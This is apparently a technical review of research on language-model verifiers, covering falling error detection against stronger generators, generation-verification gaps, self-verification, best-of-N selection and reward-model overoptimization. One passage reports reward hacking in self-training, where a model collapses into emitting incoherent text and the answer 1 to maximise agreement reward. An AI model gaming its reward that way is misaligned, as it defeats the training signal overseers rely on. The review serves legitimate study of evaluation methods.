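A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, while a weak one also fails on easy ones, so a difference in TNR between them might only reflect the difficulty of the problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed TNR on problems every generator got wrong at least once, and TPR on problems every generator got right at least once. For each rate, they drew one solution per problem from each generator, so that every problem counted equally, and averaged over eight draws.

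In all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers, TNR fell as generators got stronger. TPR changed much less. It was mostly above 70% even for weak generators and approached 100% for strong ones, so verifiers rarely rejected a strong generator's solution, right or wrong.

Errors in the answer keys could exaggerate the fall in TNR. If a key is wrong, every generator appears to fail, and the problem stays in the comparison. The strong generator's answer may then be right but marked wrong, and a verifier that accepts it is marked down. But for wrong keys to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, about three quarters of the strong generator's "wrong" solutions would have to be right, which is hard to believe.

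### Contradictions and coherent mistakes

One of the paper's examples shows how a verifier can catch a weak generator's mistake but miss a strong generator's mistake on the same problem. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. Since 2 is the only even prime, the sum is even if both choose 2 (probability 1/36) or both choose an odd prime (25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

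Llama-3.1-8B correctly listed the cases, including the one in which a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then added up all the cases and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B flagged the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution.

GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both players choose 2. The rest followed correctly from that mistake and ended at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the solution. It had reached the right answer when checking Llama's work, so it was capable of the necessary mathematics.

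Zhou and colleagues think this pattern is general. A verifier can detect a weak generator's mistakes from the text alone because the solution contradicts itself. When a strong generator makes a mistake early, its later steps are consistent with that mistake, so the verifier has to check a premise or solve the problem independently.

A test beyond single cases used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors, as the explanation predicts.

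This check is weaker than its size suggests because it compares averages across generators, so it doesn't show that the verifiers rejected the solutions with surface errors. A more direct test would compare TNR on solutions with and without surface errors from the same generator. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also a learned verifier, and the paper reports no human check of its verdicts. If it tends to overlook errors in polished solutions, it would report fewer errors for strong generators even if those errors were just as common.

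Some newer evidence fits the explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), since updated with newer models, planted errors in written explanations of images and asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find them. Each model detected 70 to 94% of contradictions but only 30 to 68% of omissions, the kind of error GPT-4o made when it forgot a case. The planted errors were artificial, though, and a generator's own omissions may be easier or harder to find.

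### What the lower TNR costs

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, so 300 of its 1,000 solutions are correct and 700 are wrong. Suppose also that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions. The 90% is an assumption, but the two TNRs were measured for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Generator's accuracy | TNR | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
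| 30% | 68% | 270 | 224 | 55% |
| 30% | 17% | 270 | 581 | 32% |
| 80% | 17% | 720 | 166 | 81% |

Filtering raises the share of correct solutions from 30% to 55% with the higher TNR, but only to 32% with the lower one. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution, the share with the lower TNR would be only 34%.

This is because acceptance multiplies the odds of being correct by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is 2.8 in the first row and 1.08 in the second. Acceptance in the second row raises the odds by only 8%, so it provides very little information.

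The first two rows keep the generator's accuracy at 30% to isolate the effect of TNR. A stronger generator is right more often, as in the last row, where 81% of accepted solutions are correct. Its accepted solutions are more reliable than the weak generator's, but the verifier contributes only one of those 81 percentage points. A user who switches to a stronger generator therefore still gets better answers, but can't count on the old verifier to improve them further.

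### Filtering helps weaker generators most

Zhou and colleagues also measured filtering directly by calculating the share of correct solutions among those a verifier accepted out of 64. If the verifier rejected all 64, they used the generator's unfiltered accuracy. This gives the expected accuracy of choosing an accepted solution at random, not the accuracy of best-of-N.

With GPT-4o as the verifier, filtering helped weak to medium generators most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points behind after it. Most comparisons showed a smaller effect, and over whole subject areas filtering usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

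Pairing a small generator with a strong verifier can also save money. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o was right 95.2% of the time on its own, using an average of 482 tokens per problem. After GPT-4o filtered Qwen3-4B's solutions, 95.4% were correct, and GPT-4o wrote only 193 tokens per prompt as the verifier. Most of that accuracy came from Qwen3-4B, which scored 93.8% without a filter.

When GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were compared as verifiers, GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators improved. On the strongest generator in that comparison, neither verifier added more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty. A developer with a limited budget may do better to test both verifiers on a small labelled sample than to assume that the larger one is worth its price.

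### Correct solutions on hard problems

On harder problems, verifiers more often make the opposite error of rejecting correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues ranked problems by the models' average success rate and found that TPR falls steadily as problems get harder, while TNR shows no consistent trend. Verifiers often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct solutions when their own answer is wrong.

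In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour. He has six balls to choose from, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o got 1/5 and rejected the solution.

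The researchers again used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to see how common this is. At each difficulty level, they sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct solutions and had the judge look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own attempt to solve the problem. On hard problems, it found mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections, so most of them must have some other cause. The judge was given the correct answer this time, so its verdicts are more credible than those on surface errors.

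A verifier that compares the generator's answer with its own can do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the verifier always chooses the same wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is zero. If the generator's mistakes split evenly between the two wrong options, half of them match the verifier's answer and the verifier accepts them, so its TNR is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. In the study, verifiers fell below 50% on hard natural-language problems, some of which have only three options.

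### When a more capable verifier helps

Models that solve more problems generally verify better too, but the benefit depends on difficulty. It was most dependable on problems of medium difficulty, where the average success rate was between 40 and 50%. On these problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve the problems (correlation above 0.9).

The relationship weakened on harder problems. On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20 to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best verifiers in the study couldn't solve these problems reliably enough to check them. If so, a model that solves nearly all of them might verify much better, and the plateau would be due more to the limits of 2025 models than to anything inherent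 in hard problems.

A verifier's ability to solve a problem also stops predicting how well it verifies solutions when the problems are very easy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. The Paul and Jesse case suggests one reason, which is that a verifier may accept a wrong solution to a problem it can solve itself.

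### Reasoning verifiers and other prompts

Most of the verifiers wrote fairly short explanations, but the researchers also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in a mode that reasons at length before giving a verdict. In this mode, TNR still fell as generators got stronger, but less steeply. On the paper's heat maps, it fell to middling values, while the other verifiers' TNR fell to low ones. With long reasoning, errors were also easier to find on easy problems than on hard ones, which wasn't true for the other verifiers.

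TNR also fell with Qwen3-235B, a larger model, and with two other prompts for Qwen2.5-72B. One of these prompts had the verifier solve the problem before judging the solution, which should have protected it from persuasive text whenever it could find the answer itself. The trend remained, so the coherence of strong solutions probably isn't the whole explanation. The verifier may often make the same mistake as the strong generator.

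### A loss of accuracy or a shift in leniency?

Evidence from code supports this too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) repeated an earlier test of how often wrong programs pass a benchmark's standard unit tests, using a larger set of tests to determine which programs were wrong. The standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 generators, the ranking by accuracy almost matched the ranking by false positives. The stronger models' wrong programs pass more often because they work on more inputs. A persuasive style can't be the cause, since unit tests only run the code.

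For verifiers that output a score, the effect may be easier to correct. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models scoring Llama-3.1-8B's and Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. He then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With the new thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would give. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores in general, whether they were correct or not.

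This result covers only two generators from one family, so it doesn't settle the question for others. But the TNRs in *Variation in Verification* could also reflect leniency, because the verifiers accepted more of the strong generators' correct solutions as well. Suppose a verifier's scores for right and wrong solutions form two bell curves of equal width, and it starts with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 68%. If it becomes lenient enough for its TNR to fall to 17%, its TPR will rise to 99.7%. The study reports TPRs approaching 100% for strong generators, which is consistent with both leniency and a real loss of ability to tell right from wrong.

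A generative verifier that gives only a verdict has no threshold to reset. If it misses mistakes because it is too lenient, a developer can instead sample several verdicts and accept an answer only if nearly all of them are positive. This won't help if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time, which seems to happen often. In the data that Iyengar used, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH problems.

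No known study has directly replicated the 15-model comparison with generators released in 2026. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites the result but doesn't repeat the measurement. It argues that developers should test a verifier on the errors of the generator it will check, because synthetic errors or those of other models may be easier to catch. That advice holds whether verifiers miss more of a stronger generator's errors because of leniency or a real loss of accuracy.

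### Checking one's own family

A verifier may also do worse on solutions that resemble its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and compared how well models check their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models in other families. They measured the benefit by verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. In the worked example above, the gain is 25 points in the first row and 2 in the second.

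Gains from verification were largest when the verifier came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model verified its own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the models' solutions using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

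Further training in reasoning widened the difference. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as generators by an average of 35.4 points and made them more useful for checking other families, but less useful for checking themselves. One reason may be that they already check their work while solving, so the errors that remain are ones they have already missed once. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

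These comparisons don't isolate the effect of family, because the generators also differ in strength. A strong model checking itself faces a strong generator, but when it checks other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch and whose lower accuracy leaves more room for improvement. Some of the apparent advantage of checking across families could therefore come from the generator-strength effect that Zhou and colleagues measured. The family labels are also imperfect, because the study counted its DeepSeek models as a separate family even though they were built on Qwen models.

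*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects, although on a very different task. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. Even after a statistical model accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each generator's errors passed, all six verifiers had higher odds of accepting their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept about 70 to 90% of its own.

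The models probably weren't just recognising a familiar style. When Jin and colleagues had them answer the question afresh, without seeing the wrong answer, they gave that answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. A model that would repeat a mistake is poorly placed to notice it. The effect may be smaller in mathematics, where a verifier can often test an answer by substitution, than in reading medical images, which offers few such shortcuts.

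Even strong models can catch some of their own mistakes. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that three frontier models judged their own steps with an accuracy higher than the share of those steps that were correct. A verifier that accepted every step would only match that share. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions became much better at checking both their own and other models' solutions.

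Using a verifier from another model family still seems the better default, but different families can share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that the judges' combined votes were worth about two independent votes.

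## Is checking a solution easier than producing one, and when does the advantage vanish?

Asking a second model to check a solution makes most sense if checking is easier than solving, as it clearly is for some problems. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors.

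Solving a sudoku can require guesses and backtracking, while checking a finished grid means confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. As the grid grows, the work of checking grows slowly. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that the work of solving grows far faster.

Both checks are short, fixed tests that don't depend on how the solver found the answer. A long argument in prose has no such test, so the checker has to follow every step. Suppose a checker has a 98% chance of accepting each step of a correct 50-step proof, and its errors are independent. It will approve the whole proof only 36% of the time, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

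The verifier may also have to solve the problem again. In the Paul and Jesse problem, for example, a verifier had to list the cases itself to notice the one that GPT-4o left out.

### Three quantities called a gap

Researchers use "gap" for the difference in difficulty between checking and solving, but also for two quantities that they can measure on a set of sampled solutions. Take *M* problems with *N* solutions each, and let *c*ᵢ be the number of correct solutions to problem *i*. The generator's accuracy is

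*A* = (1/*M*) Σ *c*ᵢ/*N*,

and the coverage *C* is the share of problems with *c*ᵢ > 0. Let *S* be the accuracy after a verifier has chosen or filtered the solutions. Then

generation-verification gap = *S* − *A*,

coverage shortfall = *C* − *S*.

The gap is what the verifier adds, and the shortfall is what a perfect verifier could still add. Together they equal *C* − *A*.

The table gives an invented example with five problems and ten solutions to each. The verifier can either filter the solutions, so that the user gets a random accepted one, or pick the one with the highest score.

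| Problem | Correct solutions | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accuracy after filtering | Top-scoring solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 100% | Correct |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 75% | Correct |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% | Correct |
| D | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0% | Wrong |
| E | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% | Wrong |

The generator gets 19 of 50 solutions right, an accuracy of 38%, and coverage is 80%. Best-of-10 gets three of the five problems right, or 60%, which is 22 points above the generator's accuracy (the gap) and 20 points below coverage (the shortfall). Filtering gives an average accuracy of 45%, for a gap of 7 points and a shortfall of 35. Both methods use the same verifier and solutions, so a reported gap means little unless the selection method is also reported.

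### The gap in models that check themselves

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain from filtering their own solutions. They used base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and checked each solution once.

The researchers compared several kinds of check. In the simplest, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared solutions in pairs.

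The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The one-word check kept roughly the top fifth of solutions to each problem, and the written check kept those that scored at least 8.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without filtering | Gap, one-word check | Gap, written check | Relative gap, written check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1% |
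| 4 billion | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from checking itself. Song and colleagues report the same for other small models with nearly every kind of check, although with the one-word check Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points and Llama-2 7B gained 2.2. That check was also inconsistent in larger models, where it sometimes made the results worse.

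The last column divides each problem's gain by the most it could have gained, then averages over problems:

relative gap = (1/*M*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) / (1 − *a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the accuracy on problem *i* before and after filtering. With some kinds of check, including the written score, this relative gap grew with the compute used in pretraining. Song and colleagues call the growth monotonic, but the 7-billion-parameter model in the table falls below the smaller one before it. The absolute gap showed no clear trend.

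The two measures can diverge because the relative gap heavily weights problems that the generator has nearly solved. In the invented example, the relative gap is 31%, and almost two thirds of that comes from problem A, where the verifier removed a single wrong solution. Larger models have more such problems, so part of the relative gap's growth may come from removing rare mistakes on easy problems. The trend was also missing in two of the three families of instruction-trained models tested, and instruction-trained models are closer to the models people use.

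Song and colleagues then had Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models check each other's solutions. The gap rose with the verifier's pretraining compute and fell with the generator's. They attribute the fall to stronger generators making errors that are harder to detect. That fits the drop in true negative rate as generators get stronger, but a stronger generator also leaves less room for improvement. When a small model checked a larger one, the gap wasn't always positive.

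### Easy to check in principle

In theory, checking a sudoku solution is easier than producing one, but not every model gained from checking in tests by Song and colleagues. They used 288 puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid, where a checker needs to look at only 12 groups of four digits. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them on average, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Results varied even among models with about 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1 gained 5.5 points, while Llama-2 and Llama-3 lost almost one.

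The researchers suspect that the models had seen many examples of mathematics being checked in pretraining, but few of sudoku. If so, the models failed under distribution shift on a task that a few lines of code can check perfectly. The theoretical difficulty of checking a solution assumes the best available procedure, which a language model may not carry out reliably.

### Recognising a fact

Factual questions give a model much less to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 trivia questions, and no model gained even one point from filtering its own answers. They had expected this because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and rereading its answer adds little information.

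Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap for facts, but they used a different measure, comparing how often a model can recall a fact with how often it can recognise one. To control what the models had seen, they used language models to invent 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of these facts and tested both abilities throughout training.

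All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more gradually. This may be partly because recognition requires only a yes or no, while recall requires producing the whole name.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked models from 2025 and 2026 about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged a correct score and a wrong one independently, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12).

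Although the balanced accuracy is 84%, these figures don't show a 34-point gap in the sense of *S* − *A*, because a coin flip would get half the yes-or-no questions right but would almost never produce a correct score.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because their trivia questions cover well-known facts, which models can now recall as well as they recognize them. That explanation seems incomplete, since the models answered at most 46% of the questions correctly. The source of the wrong answers probably matters more. The researchers supplied the wrong scores in the basketball test, whereas the model generated the wrong answers itself in the trivia test, so they were already plausible to it.

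Another experiment by Davidson and colleagues supports this. They asked models whether a given song had held a certain chart position in a certain week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. Recognition therefore depends on how plausible the wrong answer seems to the model, and its own errors are likely to seem plausible.

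Thinking for longer also helps less with factual recall than with reasoning, because a verifier can recompute the price of Tim's streaming bundle but can't derive a lottery number. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully change overall accuracy in recall or recognition, but it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

Facts can also change, unlike the price of Tim's bundle. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both. The new training data contained nothing to show that the old answer was now wrong.

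### Training on the gap

A positive gap means that the chosen answers are better than the generator's average, so a developer can train the generator on them without an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this approach in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At each step, their model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem, and 0 otherwise. Majority voting takes the place of a learned verifier here because it selects an answer.

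The method helps on some problems and hurts on others. If 18 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer, training pushes the model toward it. If only 10 reach the right answer and 14 share the same wrong one, training reinforces the mistake. Once all 32 agree, whether right or wrong, the majority is no more accurate than a single solution, so the gap is zero. Every solution then earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from that problem.

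Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH or on old problems from a US competition, and tested it on other competition problems. At first, its accuracy roughly doubled, and it did about as well as a model trained with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. This is reward hacking, because the solutions all agree and so earn the maximum reward. Longer training on MATH also led to a collapse.

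Labels for 1% of DAPO were enough to avoid the worst of this, because the researchers could use them to see when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. Training also stayed stable when they took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. On the easiest third of DAPO, the model didn't collapse in three passes through the data, perhaps because its solutions soon agreed so often that it had little left to learn.

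Song and colleagues tested a gentler form of self-training, in which they repeatedly filtered Qwen-1.5 models' solutions to GSM8K problems and fine-tuned the models on those that remained. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. Coverage improved for small numbers of samples but fell for large ones, which suggests that the models had stopped producing some rare correct solutions. Coverage didn't fall when they filtered with the true answers instead.

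### Correct solutions that nobody picks

The coverage shortfall became prominent in 2024, when Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. On 128 MATH problems, they compared the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the accuracy of three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

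| Samples per problem | Coverage | Best selection method | Coverage shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% | 42.4 points |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% | 57.0 points |

Coverage keeps rising with more attempts because rare successes eventually turn up. If a generator solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one correct solution in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.001, that is about 10% after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues attribute the shape of the overall curve to how success rates vary across problems.

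Voting can't benefit from such rare successes. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of plain and weighted voting converges to a fixed limit as the number of sampled solutions grows. Suppose 5% of the solutions reach the right answer, with an average score of 0.9, and 40% reach the same wrong answer, with an average score of 0.3. The right answer's weight is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the wrong one's is 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the wrong answer wins however many solutions the generator writes.

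Some of the shortfall may be impossible to recover, because a solution can count toward coverage by luck. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) showed in *Keep Guessing?* that listing the most common answers in a benchmark's training set could achieve higher coverage than repeated sampling. In Brown and colleagues' results, Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right 0.27% of the time on MATH, reached 57% coverage after 10,000 attempts. It probably didn't reason its way to most of those answers.

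Lucky guesses are less of a concern on easier problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them. Most of the solutions they read to problems the model rarely solved were also valid, so a good verifier would have had sound solutions to select even for those problems.

The 41% came from a generator and a reward model that are now more than two years old, so it isn't a guide to what current verifiers can do. The contrast with automatic checks is more lasting. Brown and colleagues had a model write 250 fixes for each software bug in a set and used unit tests to choose among them, which raised the share of bugs fixed from 15.9% to 56%.

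### When a measured gap carries over

A gap measured on one set of problems can change on another even if the verifier works as well as before. The table assumes a verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, and uses the formula for the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

| Generator's accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 points |
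| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 points |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |

A developer who has measured the two rates can predict the gap on new problems from the generator's accuracy on those problems, as long as the rates stay the same. The size of an earlier gap isn't enough to make this prediction.

The rates are most likely to hold when checking follows a fixed procedure that doesn't require solving the problem. For example, multiplication checks proposed factors as reliably for a long number as for 8,051. A learned verifier's rates can also hold if the new problems are similar in kind and difficulty to the old ones, and the same generator makes the same sorts of mistakes.

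Checking a solution is unlikely to be easier than producing one when the verifier has to solve the problem in order to check it. The verifier may then have a large advantage on problems it can solve and none on harder ones, where a better verifier would matter most. For facts, the advantage depends on how often each fact appeared in the training data, so it can't be expected to extend to obscure or recent ones.

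Song and colleagues found that the best threshold for accepting a solution was similar across most models on the same task, but they warn against expecting it to transfer to a different task. They also found that requiring a solution to pass several kinds of check usually increased the gap.

Replacing or retraining the generator requires a new measurement, even if the problems stay the same. Agreement among a model's solutions was good evidence that an answer was right until the collapse on DAPO, after which the solutions agreed almost perfectly and their agreement was no longer evidence of correctness.

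## What happens when the verifier picks from many candidate solutions?

Best-of-N selection can make a verifier's rare mistakes common. If the verifier badly overrates a wrong solution, that solution is selected whenever it is among the N samples, and it is more likely to be among them as N grows.

Suppose 0.1% of a generator's samples are wrong solutions that the verifier scores above every correct one. The chance that at least one of them appears among N samples, and is therefore picked, is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 9.5% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000.

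This verifier would look almost perfect on an ordinary test. If the generator is right 10% of the time and its other wrong solutions score below the correct ones, the verifier ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one 99.9% of the time. Yet with the same problems, generator and verifier, best-of-N accuracy reaches about 95% at N = 44, then falls to 90.5% at N = 100 and 37% at N = 1,000.

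### Sampling until something passes

Some verifiers, such as unit tests, only accept or reject, so a developer can keep sampling until a solution passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts raise the chance that some solution passes, but not the chance that a passing solution is correct. On a single problem, accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted solutions that are correct. For the strict verifier in the first section's table, that ceiling is 65% when the generator is right 20% of the time.

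Stroebl and colleagues measured the accuracy ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, using the standard unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and many would have stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that stronger generators' wrong programs pass more often. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. If, hypothetically, Vicuna were right on 10% of attempts and GPT-4o on 90%, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

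Across a set of tasks, the share of passing programs that are wrong also rises with the number of attempts. A model solves the easy tasks in its first few tries, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning a program is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues examined, even ignoring the cost of computation.

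*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for mathematical reasoning. If a verifier accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones, about 9% of the passing solutions are wrong when one sample in ten passes, and about half are wrong when one in fifty passes. Human experts who rechecked accepted solutions found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed. Language-model judges underestimated this share.

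### The top of the score range

Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, but its accuracy has a similar limit. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived it from the verifier's ROC curve. To draw this curve for one problem, start with a threshold so strict that the verifier accepts nothing, then loosen it gradually and plot the TPR against the false positive rate *F*, which is 1 − TNR. Let *T*(*F*) be the height of the curve and *p* the generator's accuracy. The accuracy of best-of-N is

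1 − (1 − *p*) · *N* · ∫₀¹ [(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *T*(*F*))]^(*N*−1) d*F*.

The term in square brackets is the share of samples that score below a given wrong solution. Raised to the power *N* − 1, it gives the chance that this wrong solution beats all the others. For large *N*, that chance is close to zero except at the very top of the score range, where *F* and *T* are both near zero. If the curve starts at the origin with slope *s*, accuracy approaches

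*s*·*p* / (*s*·*p* + 1 − *p*).

If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%.

The table applies the formula to three invented verifiers and a generator that is right 20% of the time. All three rank a random correct solution above a random wrong one 80% of the time. They differ mainly in the solutions that get the highest scores:

| Verifier | What scores highest | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
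|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A mixture, with slope 4 at the origin | 20% | 29.6% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 60% of the correct solutions | 20% | 29.6% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 1% of the wrong solutions | 20% | 29.6% | 70% | 45% | 0% |

At N = 2, the three verifiers give the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on *p* and on how often the verifier ranks a correct solution above a wrong one. At N = 10, selection with verifier C is still nearly as accurate as with B. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the verifier, results at small N are compatible with anything from complete failure to perfect accuracy at large N.

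They also prove that more samples can lower accuracy on a problem only if the ROC curve isn't concave, which means that somewhere in the score range, a higher score makes a solution less likely to be correct. That is true of C, whose highest scores all go to wrong solutions.

A small labelled test can easily miss such a flaw. A test with 100 wrong solutions has a 37% chance of containing none of the kind that C overrates. For the verifier in the opening example, a test with 1,000 samples also has a 37% chance of missing the flaw, yet best-of-1,000 would usually pick a wrong solution. The test therefore has to be several times larger than N to make missing such a flaw unlikely. Under distribution shift, even a very large test on the old problems may not contain the wrong solutions that now score highest.

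Evaluating the selected solutions separately gives a more direct measure. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does this for confidence by computing calibration error on only the selected answers.

Dorner and colleagues tested their theory with generative verifiers from the Qwen3 and Llama families, which reasoned about a solution and then scored it from 0 to 10. For a few GSM8K questions, they sampled 1,000 solutions each, estimated the ROC curves, and used them to predict accuracy closely. Across the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers when choosing from a few samples, but Qwen3-32B did better as the number grew.

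### Reward models in 2022

Researchers had seen accuracy rise and then fall under selection before they studied this pattern in reasoning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked with reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, used these for best-of-*n* selection, and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

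The gold score first rose and then fell as *n* grew. It followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

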